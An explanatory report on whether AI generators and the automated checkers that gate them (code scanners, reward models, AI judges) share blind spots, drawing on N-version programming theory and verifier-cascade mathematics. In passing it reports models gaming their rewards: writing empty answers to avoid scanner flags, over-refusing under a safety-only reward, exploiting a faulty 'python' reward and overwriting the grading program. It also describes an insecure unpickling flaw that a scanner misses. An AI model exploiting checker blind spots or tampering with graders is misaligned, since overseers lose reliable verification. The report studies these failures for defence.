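# Correlated blind spots between AI generators and the automated checkers that gate them

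## Generators, checkers and the claim that they miss the same errors

Large language models write code, answer questions and draft documents faster than people can read the results, so the companies that build and use these models leave much of the checking to machines. Code written by a model may have to pass one security scanner during the model's training and another before anyone merges it into a product. Chat replies go through a similar pair of checks. A second check is most useful when it catches errors the first one missed. If the checks have a correlated blind spot, they miss the same errors, and the second adds cost and confidence but little protection.

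Benchmarks are the usual suspected cause. Developers tune both generators and checkers on public collections of test problems, so a kind of error that those collections leave out may also be missing from both the generator's training and the checker's rules.

### One program on its way to a user

*Position* (Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues, 2026), a paper on the pitfalls of secure code generation, contains an example of an insecure login function. Its *generator*, the AI model that produced the output, was a code model running SVEN, a method for steering such models towards secure code. The function takes a login token from a web request's header, decodes it and "unpickles" the result, which means using a Python routine to rebuild a stored object from bytes. Anyone can send a token, and unpickling can execute instructions hidden in the bytes, so an attacker can run their own code on the server.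 The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), the standard public catalogue of software weakness types, lists this fault as CWE-502.

A *checker* is any automated procedure that accepts, rejects or scores an output, and it may be applied to generated code while the generator is still being trained. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) trains a model by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes attempts, receives a numerical reward for each and adjusts. Code that passes its tests still loses reward if it triggers serious findings from Bandit, a *static analyzer*, or scanner, which looks for flaws in source code without running it. Bandit serves here as a *training filter*, a checker whose verdicts shape the generator by selecting training data, giving reward or guiding revisions. In *PurpCode*, Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) used one scanner, Amazon's CodeGuru, at several stages. They sampled eight answers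 per prompt and fine-tuned the model on an answer that passed, then made the scanner's verdict part of the reward, and also used it to score some of their results. The filter can also be a model, as in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026), where a learned vulnerability detector supplies the reward.

After training, a checker called the *release gate* decides whether a finished output is used, merged or shown. On the code-hosting platform GitHub, the Copilot coding agent runs the project's own tests and style checks on its code. It then runs CodeQL (a scanner that follows data through a program), a lookup of known flaws in third-party packages, a search for leaked passwords and keys, and an AI code review. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools* (2026) lists these as the default steps, which administrators can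 switch off one by one. Code from the Claude and Codex agents now gets the CodeQL, package and secret checks too, according to GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026). If the tools find a problem, the agent tries to repair it before finalizing the change, so the gate also guides revision.

CodeQL reports nothing wrong with the login function. Tessa and colleagues trace the miss to the error-handling block around the dangerous call, where the scanner stops tracking the attacker's data. Bandit flags the function, and so does GPT-4o acting as an *AI judge*, a language model that grades or compares outputs. Including Bandit in the gate would have stopped the fault, which CodeQL alone would have let through to the user.

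The function here is a *miss* for CodeQL, meaning a faulty output that a checker accepts. A checker's *miss rate* is the share of faulty outputs it accepts. If CodeQL fails in the same way at nearly every block of this kind, it has a *blind spot*, a class of errors that it misses nearly every time, though one function is not enough to establish that. If CodeQL had been the training filter, the fault would be a *surviving error*, one in an output that has passed an earlier check. The relevant measure would then be the *conditional miss rate*, the share of one checker's surviving errors that a second checker also misses. Measuring any of these quantities requires a *reference check*, a slower and stronger test that a study takes as the truth, such as a working exploit, a proof or an expert's review.

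For chat replies, the usual training filter is a *reward model*, which is trained to score outputs so that its scores can steer the generator. The gate is a content classifier that labels the reply safe or unsafe, sometimes while the generator is still writing it. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of safety classifiers that does both jobs. One variant supplied the safety reward for training a small chat model, Qwen3-4B, and another monitors replies word by word as they appear.

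### Three claims inside one

Every checker misses something. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, counts 99 papers that discuss their own tool's limitations, including language features the tool does not handle and behaviour that appears only when the program runs. A second check can still be useful. If two scanners each miss 30% of faults, and their misses are independent, together they miss only 9%. The claim about correlated blind spots is stronger, and it contains three statements that evidence can support or refute separately.

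1. *Concentration.* The errors left after a filter lie mostly where that filter misses.
2. *Overlap.* A later checker misses those surviving errors more often than it misses errors in general.
3. *Common origin.* The overlap exists because developers built and tuned the generator and the checkers on the same benchmarks.

The easiest claim to believe is that repeated training concentrates the errors a checker misses. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) studies a loop in which a cheap model answers, a stronger model checks, and each rejected answer becomes a training example with a correction attached. Wrong answers that the checker accepts never enter the training set, so the loop has no direct means of removing them. The share of errors missed depends on the pair of models. On grade-school mathematics, the same checker missed 12% of the errors made by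 a model with half a billion parameters and 55% of those made by a model with 14 billion. Rajput and colleagues could not observe errors concentrating over successive rounds of real training, because the corrective training made their models worse with every teacher they tried. They showed the effect only in a synthetic classification task.

The login function shows that concentration does not imply overlap, because Bandit would still have caught an error that survived CodeQL. Testing for overlap requires comparing how often the second checker misses errors that survived the first with how often it misses errors in general. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) uses the phrase "generator-verifier blind-spot alignment" for errors that a generator tends to make and its checker fails to catch. It argues that a checker can be poor at catching its own generator's errors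 even if it is excellent at catching random ones, so testing with planted or borrowed errors gives the wrong answer.

The Qwen3Guard experiment allows a rough version of the comparison. To avoid grading the trained model with the classifier that had trained it, the Qwen team used two other checkers, a large Qwen model as AI judge and a classifier named WildGuard. Before training, the judge rated 47.5% of replies safe and WildGuard 64.7%. After training on a reward that mixed safety with helpfulness, the judge rated 86.5% safe and WildGuard 98.1%. If the judge is taken as the reference, WildGuard missed at least 33% of unsafe replies before training (17.2 points out of 52.5) and at least 86% afterward (11.6 out of 13.5). Because both figures are minimums, they don't prove that the miss rate rose. But for it to have been 86% before training, about four fifths of WildGuard's flags would have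 had to fall on replies that the judge rated safe. The comparison is weakest in its use of the judge as the reference. If the judge is simply stricter than WildGuard, training that removes flagrant cases and leaves borderline ones would produce the same pattern without a shared blind spot.

Rajput and colleagues run into the same ambiguity and distinguish two possible causes of a high miss rate. The generator and checker may share failure modes, so that the checker accepts the errors the generator tends to make. Or the generator's errors may be subtle enough that an unrelated checker would miss them too.

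Scanners can agree for reasons unrelated to benchmarks, so their agreement is not enough to show a common origin. *SPLASH* (2026) points out that scanners do well at finding dangerous code, but that a missing check, such as an absent authorization test, often leaves no pattern for a rule to match. Pattern-matching scanners will tend to miss such flaws whatever they were tuned on. Scanners can also agree because they share rules. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) notes that Bandit and Semgrep, a rival scanner, have some rules in common.

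A common origin is possible, because some methods were evaluated with the same tools or test material. Tessa and colleagues report that SVEN and a successor, SafeCoder, both measured security with CodeQL on sets of 60 scenarios, and that two other methods drew test material from one earlier study of GitHub Copilot. But they also complain that the field uses too many incompatible datasets and scanners for anyone to compare results, which is hard to reconcile with the idea of a single benchmark shaping everything.

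### The rival expectation

Training against a filter could also work better than the filter itself. A generator that loses reward whenever it unpickles untrusted data may stop unpickling login tokens altogether. It would then stop producing the login function, including the version with the error-handling block that CodeQL cannot follow. On this view, the generator learns from the filter's findings to avoid the underlying fault, even in code that the filter could not have flagged.

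In a synthetic task run by Rajput and colleagues, training also reduced the errors that the checker could not detect. The error rate in delivered answers would have stayed near 33% if training had left those errors untouched, but it fell to 25%. They call this difference self-healing. A checker with no blind spot, running in the same loop, brought delivered errors to zero, so self-healing achieved only about a quarter of the possible reduction.

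Work on real code models is also encouraging, though less directly. *SecureVibe* (2026) tested its security-trained models on tasks involving weakness types absent from the training data, including 48 such types in one benchmark, and reports that the training carried over. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (2026) trained models on C and C++ code and tested them on CodeQL's standard benchmark, including on weakness types new to the models. CodeLlama-7B produced 27 vulnerabilities with the paper's self-play method and 50 with ordinary fine-tuning. In another comparison, ordinary fine-tuning raised the count from the untrained model's 30 to 58, which the paper attributes to the tendency of ordinary fine-tuning to memorize particular fixes. Whether a generator learns the fault or only the fix therefore seems to depend on the training method. This evidence is limited, though, because the filter may still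 catch weakness types that are new to the generator, and a benchmark built around a scanner reveals little about faults the scanner can't detect.

The PurpCode results show how hard it is to tell the two expectations apart. After training against CodeGuru, a 14-billion-parameter model went from 39.6% to 98.4% secure on a benchmark scored by a different scanner, CodeQL. Liu and colleagues also report improvement in languages other than Python, the focus of their training. Both findings fit the rival expectation. On another benchmark, which also runs the code against tests, the same model rose from 48% to 52%. One explanation is that the two scanners overlook the same faults and the tests expose them. Another is that the second benchmark uses different tasks and requires programs to work as well as be secure, so a model can fail it without writing vulnerable code. Lunghi and colleagues compared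 scanner and test verdicts on the same programs. Scanner guidance significantly raised the share of working, alert-free programs in 12 of 12 comparisons, but the share confirmed as secure in only 2.

### Selection, optimisation and evasion

A filter can act on a generator's errors in two ways. *Selection* discards the outputs that fail and leaves the generator unchanged. Under selection alone, the remaining errors are concentrated among those the filter misses almost by definition, because every faulty output that remains is one the filter accepted. *Optimisation* changes the generator so that more of its outputs pass. Errors the filter cannot detect may then become rarer, which is the rival expectation, stay as common as before, or become more common. Many training recipes combine the two, as PurpCode did when it fine-tuned a model on answers that a scanner had selected.

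Optimising a model against a checker sometimes has no more effect than using the checker to select among the model's outputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained models on short Python problems with one of two sets of tests as the reward, a loose original set or a stricter extension. The loose tests gave 8.37 points more reward but led to no measured change in ability on held-out problems. In the model family that the study audited exhaustively, about half of the wrongly rewarded programs were actually faulty, while the rest had only failed the stricter tests. But the untrained model had already been writing the same wrong programs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports that the volume of these errors did not grow over 800 training steps.

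By contrast, in one controlled arithmetic experiment in the survey, a checker that wrongly rewarded the word "python" reduced the share of correct answers from 85.6% to 0.6%. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the damage depends less on how often a checker errs than on whether the generator can find and reproduce the error. By that standard, CodeQL's trouble with error handling deserves some attention, since error-handling blocks are common in Python and a generator in training would probably find the gap by chance.

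A generator can get faults past a checker by accident. The claim about correlated blind spots does not require deliberate evasion, in which a generator recognizes a checker and shapes a fault to get past it. Reinforcement learning makes whatever the checker accepts more frequent, whether or not the generator plans it. Liu and colleagues found early on that their model had learned to write no code at all, because an empty answer never triggers a scanner, and they had to reserve full reward for answers that contained code. When the Qwen team rewarded Qwen3-4B for safety alone, its refusal rate rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The survey does include models that learned to overwrite the program that graded them, which is closer to deliberate evasion but does not depend on the checker's blind spots.

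## Why separately built checks can fail together

Two checkers can miss the same errors even if their developers never shared code, data or advice. The best early evidence comes from *N-version programming*, a technique for making critical software more reliable. Separate teams write several versions of a program from one specification, every version runs on every input, and the system uses the majority's answer, so each version checks the others. How much the vote improves reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently.

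### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine versions of a small anti-missile program, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. The program reads simulated radar reflections, works out which of 15 mostly geometric conditions they satisfy, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with one another, but they could consult any reference book. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson drew a new set for each version, because a shared set would have filtered the same faults out of all of them.

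They then ran every version on a million random inputs. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 output values differed from those of a heavily tested reference program. Even by this strict standard, the versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%.

If the versions fail independently, their individual failure rates give the chance that none fails on an input and the chance that exactly one does. Subtracting both from 1 gives the chance that two or more fail together. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a post on the software blog Shape of Code, calculates that this would produce 127 coincident failures over a million inputs. The experiment produced 1,255. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level. On two of the inputs, eight of the 27 versions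 failed.

Two versions whose programmers had studied on opposite sides of the country, one in Virginia and one in Irvine, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. The Virginia version failed on 2,297 inputs and the Irvine version on 936. If their failures were independent, they would have shared about two, but they shared 325. The Virginia version failed on 0.23% of all inputs, but on 35% of the inputs where the Irvine version failed.

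About half of the 45 faults in the programs involved more than one version. Several programmers checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them. They remembered that an angle of zero means a straight line but forgot that 180 degrees does too. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another, and the first version failed every time the second did. A shared fault may cause few shared failures, though. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong results at limited precision, but this fault made versions fail together on only eight inputs.

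Knight and Leveson offered two main explanations for the common faults. Some parts of the problem may be harder, so different people get them wrong in the same way. Or compilers and tests may catch idiosyncratic mistakes but leave the misconceptions that many programmers share. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations. The second is an early form of the claim that filtering concentrates errors in particular places.

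### Objections and repeats

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students disputed the result. Knight and Leveson quote their objections and answer them one at a time in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics thought 200 acceptance tests were far too few for critical software. They also objected that the programmers were students who had followed no prescribed development method, and that the program was too small to allow much variety in design. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous method would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. He and his colleagues pointed to their own experiments, in which different versions had rarely contained identical faults.

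The reply is strongest on this last point. The UCLA group counted identical faults but did not test whether failures were statistically independent. Versions can fail on the same input because of faults that look unrelated and sit in different parts of the code, as many of the Virginia and Irvine versions did. Knight and Leveson also cite a later NASA study of 20 versions written at four universities, which rejected independence too. John Kelly, one of the critics, belonged to the group that ran it. The 200 test cases were only an entry requirement, and the students had already debugged their programs before facing them.

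The objection about size is harder to dismiss, because each version was a few hundred lines long and Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they had studied. They did not conclude that redundancy is useless, and their reply gives an average failure rate of 0.004% for groups of three versions, compared with 0.07% for single versions.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They gave the original specification to 23 models running in five agent systems and asked for programs in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 entry tests. When these 48 were run on a million inputs, two or more failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Voting in groups of three still cut the average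 number of failures from 387 to 131, and more than two thirds of the possible groups never failed.

Writing the program in another language offered little protection. Shape of Code counts the inputs on which two or more programs in the same language failed, and finds 426 for Pascal and 424 each for Python and Rust. Since there were only 429 inputs with coincident failures overall, at least 416 of them made two or more programs fail in each of the three languages.

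The two experiments led to different conclusions about where the shared faults came from. Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification, including ambiguous passages. Knight and Leveson, who used the same specification, thought none of the common faults in their experiment involved an ambiguity or gap in it. Shape of Code notes that people often suspect a shared specification of causing common mistakes, but knows of no published study that tests the idea.

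Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, went beyond the anti-missile program and tested twelve language models on 224 programming-contest problems. Combining five programs by majority vote raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When a single model wrote all the programs, that share was less than 30%. The choice of models mattered much more than the programming language or prompt style.

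### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee had already published a theory that explains such results when Knight and Leveson's journal paper appeared. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985), they imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written a program. They define each input's *intensity* as the proportion of that population whose version would fail on it. Later writers call this the input's difficulty.

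Suppose two programmers, picked at random, work without any contact. If 10% of the population would fail on a certain input, the chance that both fail on it is 10% of 10%, or 1%. For any one input, then, the two versions do fail independently. Dependence appears when the inputs vary. The overall chance of a double failure is the average of the squared difficulty, and the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

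P(both fail) = (average difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

If the versions failed independently, only the first term would remain. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. In practice, some inputs are harder than others, so separately written versions of this kind will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, however strictly the programmers are kept apart.

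Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins. Both coins have a 40% chance of landing tails under one set of conditions and a 60% chance under another, and the two sets are equally likely. Each coin therefore lands tails half the time overall. If the tosses were independent, both would land tails with probability 0.25, but the actual probability is half of 0.16 plus half of 0.36, or 0.26. Neither coin affects the other, but seeing the first land tails makes the 60% conditions more likely, just as seeing one version fail makes it more likely that the input was hard.

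The gap is tiny for the coins but can be very large for reliable software. Eckhardt and Lee give a hypothetical case in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures, the hardest inputs cause a tenth of programmers' versions to fail, and the average failure rate is 0.02%. An engineer who assumes independence would calculate that five versions are enough to get the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion, when it actually takes 17.

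### Methods with different weak points

Eckhardt and Lee assume that every version comes from the same population, so an input that is hard for one team is equally hard for the next. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the teams use different methods, each with its own pattern of difficulty. A covariance then replaces the variance in the formula. It equals the average of the product of the two difficulties minus the product of their averages. The covariance is positive if inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, it is negative, and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would.

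*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) distinguishes between leaving diversity to natural variation among teams and forcing it, for example by requiring different tools or programming languages. Forcing diversity has drawbacks. Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 aircraft, but Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping the teams separate would have restricted the conversations between software and system engineers that help catch errors in the requirements.

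The work above concerns programs that check one another by voting. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the same mathematics to procedures that look for faults in a single program, such as testing and code inspection. These procedures are checkers as this report uses the term, and the paper's model gives a formula for the conditional miss rate.

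### The miss rate on surviving errors

Suppose a generator's errors come in types, and type *i* makes up a share p(*i*) of them. Checker A misses an error of this type with probability a(*i*), and checker B misses it with probability b(*i*). A's overall miss rate is the average of a(*i*), weighted by p(*i*).

Running A changes the shares. Types that A usually catches become rarer among the remaining errors, and types that A usually misses become more common. The new share of type *i* is p(*i*) × a(*i*), divided by A's miss rate. B's miss rate on the survivors is the average of b(*i*) under these new shares, which works out as the original average of a(*i*) × b(*i*), divided by A's miss rate. By the definition of covariance, the average of that product equals the product of the two ordinary miss rates plus the covariance of a and b. Dividing through gives the result:

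P(B misses, given that A missed) = P(B misses) + Cov(a, b) ÷ P(A misses)

Suppose checker B examines the errors that checker A missed. B's miss rate on those errors is its ordinary miss rate plus a second term, the covariance of the two checkers' miss probabilities divided by A's miss rate. Littlewood and colleagues prove that B does worse on the errors A missed than on errors in general if and only if the covariance is positive.

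The derivation assumes that A and B miss any particular error independently of each other. If A and B are scanners that each give the same verdict whenever they are rerun on the same code, this assumption holds automatically when each faulty output counts as its own type, because each scanner's verdict on that type is fixed. The assumption can fail if a type covers many different outputs.

An example with two types of error shows how much the covariance matters. Of all errors, 80% are easy and 20% are hard. Checker A misses 10% of the easy errors and 90% of the hard ones. Out of 100 errors, it misses 8 easy ones and 18 hard ones, so its overall miss rate is 26%. Hard errors are 20% of the original errors but 69% of the ones it misses (18 out of 26). The second checker could be any of three candidates, each of which also misses 26% of errors overall.

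| Second checker | Miss rate, easy errors | Miss rate, hard errors | Miss rate, all errors | Covariance with A | Miss rate, A's survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same profile as A | 10% | 90% | 26% | +0.102 | 65% |
| Unaffected by difficulty | 26% | 26% | 26% | 0 | 26% |
| Better on hard errors | 30% | 10% | 26% | −0.026 | 16% |

These three would get the same score on a test set of ordinary errors. When placed behind A, the one with A's profile lets through 17 of the original 100 errors, and the one that does better on hard errors lets through about 4. Anyone who assumed independence would expect about 7 in each case.

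Because the covariance is divided by A's miss rate, even a small covariance can have a large effect when A rarely misses. In the pair of student programs described above, the covariance is only about 0.0003, but the Irvine version's failure rate is about 0.0009. Dividing by such a small number accounts for nearly all of the rise from 0.23% to 35%.

The formula covers only selection. If the generator learns from the filter, the mix of errors that get past it can shift further. Suppose that in the example, training halves the hard errors that get past A, from 18 to 9, and leaves the 8 easy ones unchanged. A second checker with A's profile then misses 52% of the remaining errors. If training instead doubles the hard errors to 36, the second checker misses 75%. The covariance among the original errors does not indicate which will happen.

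Littlewood and colleagues estimated the covariance in an experiment on railway-signalling software. The experimenters seeded two programs with eight faults each, and trained students either to inspect the code or to test its behaviour. Each fault's miss probability is the share of students who overlooked it. In the second program, inspectors and testers often missed different faults, and the covariance was −0.038. One fault was missed by 15% of inspectors and 94% of testers, and another by 81% of inspectors and 28% of testers. Testing missed 49% of all faults in that program but, by the formula, would miss only 41% of those an inspector had overlooked. A second inspector would miss 58% of them, compared with 44% of all faults. In the first program, the covariance was slightly positive, at 0.004, and testing would miss 48% of the faults an inspector had overlooked, compared with 47% of all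 faults.

These estimates come from 27 inspectors and 36 testers who worked on 16 planted faults, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But they do show that the covariance can be negative in practice, and that its sign can differ between two programs that the same people checked by the same methods.

### Choosing a second defence

A checker with a higher overall miss rate can therefore be the better second check. In the example, a checker that misses 35% of easy and hard errors alike is worse overall than a near-copy of A, which misses 26%. But it misses only 35% of the errors that get past A, while the near-copy misses 65%. Littlewood and colleagues prove a general version of this. If two procedures would be equally effective when applied twice, applying each once removes more faults than applying either one twice. This holds even if their covariance is positive, as long as their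 patterns of difficulty differ.

However, a second checker can have different weaknesses from A and still miss most of the errors that get past A. A checker that misses 80% of easy errors and 60% of hard ones has a negative covariance with A, yet it would miss 66% of those errors, about as many as the near-copy.

Safety engineers call the use of several overlapping protections *defence in depth*. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply the idea to techniques for keeping AI systems from causing harm. They imagine ten techniques, each with a 10% chance of failing, and a disaster that happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is one in ten billion. If all ten fail in exactly the same circumstances, the chance is still 10%, which is worse than relying on a single technique with a 1% chance of failure.

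Dung and Mai then compare seven techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them. These conditions include a sudden jump in AI capabilities and early deception, in which a system in training pretends to share its developers' aims. Three of the techniques fit easily into how companies now train models: reinforcement learning from human feedback, the same method with an AI supplying the feedback, and weak-to-strong generalization, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. Five of the seven conditions might defeat all three, so using them together may add little safety.

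Other pairings look better, such as AI debate with representation engineering. In AI debate, two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. In Dung and Mai's table, the only condition that clearly threatens both techniques is a model generalizing dangerously from its safety training. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that shares its weaknesses with the rest.

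The general argument follows from the mathematics, but the table is a set of judgements, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. For one technique, iterated amplification, the table and the text disagree about whether deception and collusion are threats. The yes-or-no entries show that a condition could defeat two techniques, but not how likely the condition is or how much it raises each technique's chance of failing, both of which affect the covariance. Some conditions, such as a sudden jump in capability, may arise only once, in which case nobody could estimate the covariance by counting failures.

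### The sign and size of the covariance

Code scanners and AI judges encounter thousands of errors, so the covariance between two checkers' misses can be estimated by counting. It has to be measured because the theory doesn't determine its sign or size. Two checkers that work in the same way, or two content classifiers trained on the same labelled examples, will probably have a positive covariance. A scanner and a test suite might have a negative one, since a flaw that is hard to see in the code can be obvious when the program runs.

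The covariance also depends on the generator, because it is an average over the errors that actually occur. The same two checkers can have a large covariance on one model's errors and almost none on another's. In the two-type example, the covariance between A and its near-copy is 0.102 when a fifth of the errors are hard. It would be 0.16 if half were hard, and zero if all were, because every error would then be equally hard. In that last case, the near-copy would miss 90% of the errors that got past A, the same share as it would miss of all errors. Planted or borrowed errors can therefore give the wrong figure for the generator in use.

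How a study sorts errors into types also affects how independent two checks appear. Littlewood and colleagues repeated their railway calculation with only two broad classes of fault, using the average miss rate for each class. The estimated share of faults left behind hardly changed for one inspection followed by one round of testing. For two inspections it fell from 24.4% to 20.7%, because averaging removed the differences between faults within a class. Grouping vulnerabilities by CWE type could likewise make two similar scanners look more independent than they are.

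Good checkers are especially hard to assess because they rarely miss the same error. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical software needs. Testing is also difficult at much lower reliability. If two checkers each miss 1% of errors, independence predicts that both will miss one error in 10,000. According to the 2001 review by Littlewood and colleagues, showing with 99% confidence that the true rate is no higher would take about 46,000 trials in a row without a failure. For a pair of checkers, each trial would be an output that a reference check had confirmed was faulty.

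Even an exact value for the covariance would not show whether a shared benchmark had caused it. The students at Virginia and Irvine worked from a common specification but did not tune their programs on a common benchmark, and the programs failed together ten times as often as independence predicts.

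## Stacked checks and the measurement of independence

Release pipelines often contain more than two checks, and an AI judge can evaluate the same answer as many times as the budget allows. The gain from each additional check depends on how its misses overlap with those of the other checks, and assuming independence causes larger errors as the number of checks grows.

### The Odds Law

Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, describes the best case, in which checks err independently. The law deals in odds. If 55% of a generator's answers are correct, the odds of correctness are 55 to 45, or 1.22. Suppose a checker accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of faulty ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it accepts 440 of the 550 correct ones and 90 of the 450 faulty ones. The odds among accepted answers are 440 to 90, or 4.89, which is four times the starting odds. Four is also the ratio of the two acceptance rates,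 and by Bayes' rule the same factor applies whatever the starting odds:

odds after acceptance = odds before × P(accept, given correct) ÷ P(accept, given faulty)

A second checker multiplies the odds again by its own factor, provided its verdicts are independent of the first checker's both among correct answers and among faulty ones. Five such checks, each with a factor of four, raise accuracy from 55% to 99.92%. Aksu estimates that a majority vote among the generator's own answers would need about 1,400 samples to reach 99.9%.

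A check with a factor of 1 adds nothing. Even a good check's factor falls towards 1 on the remaining answers if it rereads evidence that an earlier check has already used. Training can also bring the factor to 1, because a generator rewarded for acceptance may come to produce faulty answers that the checker accepts as readily as correct ones. This can happen however well the checker does on ordinary answers. Aksu left open the case in which checks have partly correlated errors.

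### Why later checks face harder errors

Jiangang Han took up that case a month later in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*. Under the Odds Law, every faulty answer has the same chance of passing a check. Han instead gives each error its own miss probability, α, the chance that a single check accepts it. He assumes at first that correct answers always pass.

An error with miss probability α gets past *k* checks with probability α^k. The average of α^k over all the errors the generator makes is called the *k*-th moment of α, written m(*k*), and it is the share of errors that survive *k* checks. If a share *p* of the answers is correct at the start, the accepted answers consist of that share *p* plus the surviving errors, (1 − *p*) × m(*k*). Therefore:

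accuracy after *k* checks = *p* ÷ [*p* + (1 − *p*) × m(*k*)]

If every error has the same α, m(*k*) is α^k and the formula reduces to the Odds Law. If α varies, m(*k*) is larger than the *k*th power of the average α, so more errors survive.

The next check's miss rate on the errors that survive *k* checks is m(*k* + 1) ÷ m(*k*). For the second check, this equals the average α plus the ratio of α's variance to its average, which is Littlewood and colleagues' formula for the conditional miss rate, applied to two checkers with the same profile. Each check mostly removes errors with a low α, so the errors that reach the next check have a higher average α.

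In Han's main example, half the answers are correct at the start, the average miss probability is 30%, and two verdicts on the same error have a correlation of 0.3. He assumes that α follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, here *a* = 0.7 and *b* = 1.63. After *j* checks, the next one misses a share (*a* + *j*) ÷ (*a* + *b* + *j*) of the surviving errors. The table follows the 1,000 faulty answers in a starting pool of 2,000.

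| Check | Miss rate on errors that reach it | Errors left | Errors left if independent | Accuracy | Accuracy if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 300 | 300 | 76.9% | 76.9% |
| 2 | 51% | 153 | 90 | 86.7% | 91.7% |
| 3 | 62% | 95 | 27 | 91.3% | 97.4% |
| 4 | 69% | 66 | 8 | 93.8% | 99.2% |
| 5 | 74% | 49 | 2 | 95.3% | 99.8% |

Five checks give an accuracy of 95.3%, compared with the 99.8% expected if they were independent, so the actual error rate is about 20 times the expected one. After ten checks, it is about 3,000 times the expected rate. Each independent check would remove 70% of the remaining errors. In Han's model, once the stack is long, the number of checks has to double to remove about two thirds of the remaining errors.

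### Ceilings and harmful checks

In that example accuracy still slowly approaches 100%, because no error has an α of exactly 1. A true blind spot keeps accuracy below a fixed limit. Suppose half of 1,000 answers start out wrong and 10% of the errors escape every check. Even if the checks remove the other 450 wrong answers, they accept 500 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, an accuracy of 91%. Adding more checks cannot raise the odds that an accepted answer is correct to more than ten times their starting value.

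Added checks can also lower accuracy, because real checkers reject some correct answers. Han keeps the same errors and lets correct answers also vary in their chance of passing each check, with an average of 67%. One check raises accuracy from 50% to 69.0%, and five raise it to 78.7%. Accuracy then falls to 75.1% after ten checks and 62.3% after 20. On average, each check still accepts correct answers more than twice as often as faulty ones, so the Odds Law would predict steady improvement.

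The sixth check is the first to raise the share of errors among the answers that pass. Of the answers that pass the first five checks, 78% of the errors pass the sixth, compared with 76% of the correct answers. By then, nearly all the remaining errors are of a kind the checker rarely catches, and few correct answers are as likely to pass. The stack rejects most correct answers well before that point, since only 18% pass all of the first five checks.

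### The exchangeability assumption

Han assumes that the checks are *exchangeable*. In his model, every check has the same chance of missing a given error, and the verdicts on that error are independent. This suits repeated readings by one AI judge, or by several judges with the same weaknesses, but CodeQL followed by a test suite needs a separate miss profile for each check, as in Littlewood and colleagues' formula. If a scanner always returns the same verdict on the same code, each error has an α of 0 or 1 and the correlation is 1, so running the scanner again catches no more errors.

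Han tested the theory only on simulated data. His method used eight verdicts on each of 4,000 cases to predict an accuracy of 95.4% after five checks, and the true figure was 95.3%. The simulated verdicts satisfied the model's assumptions, so the result supports the estimation method but does not show how real checkers behave.

Real repeated verdicts show the same slowdown. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026), an AI auditor from a different company than the generator read 110 faulty programs that had passed their visible tests but failed hidden ones. A single reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs on average. If the programs had been equally hard and the readings independent, eight readings together would have flagged about 60%. They flagged 30.0%, along with 16.0% of a sample of correct programs. At those rates, auditing all 1,020 programs that had passed the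 visible tests would raise the share of correct programs among those accepted from 89% to 91%, but would reject about 146 correct ones.

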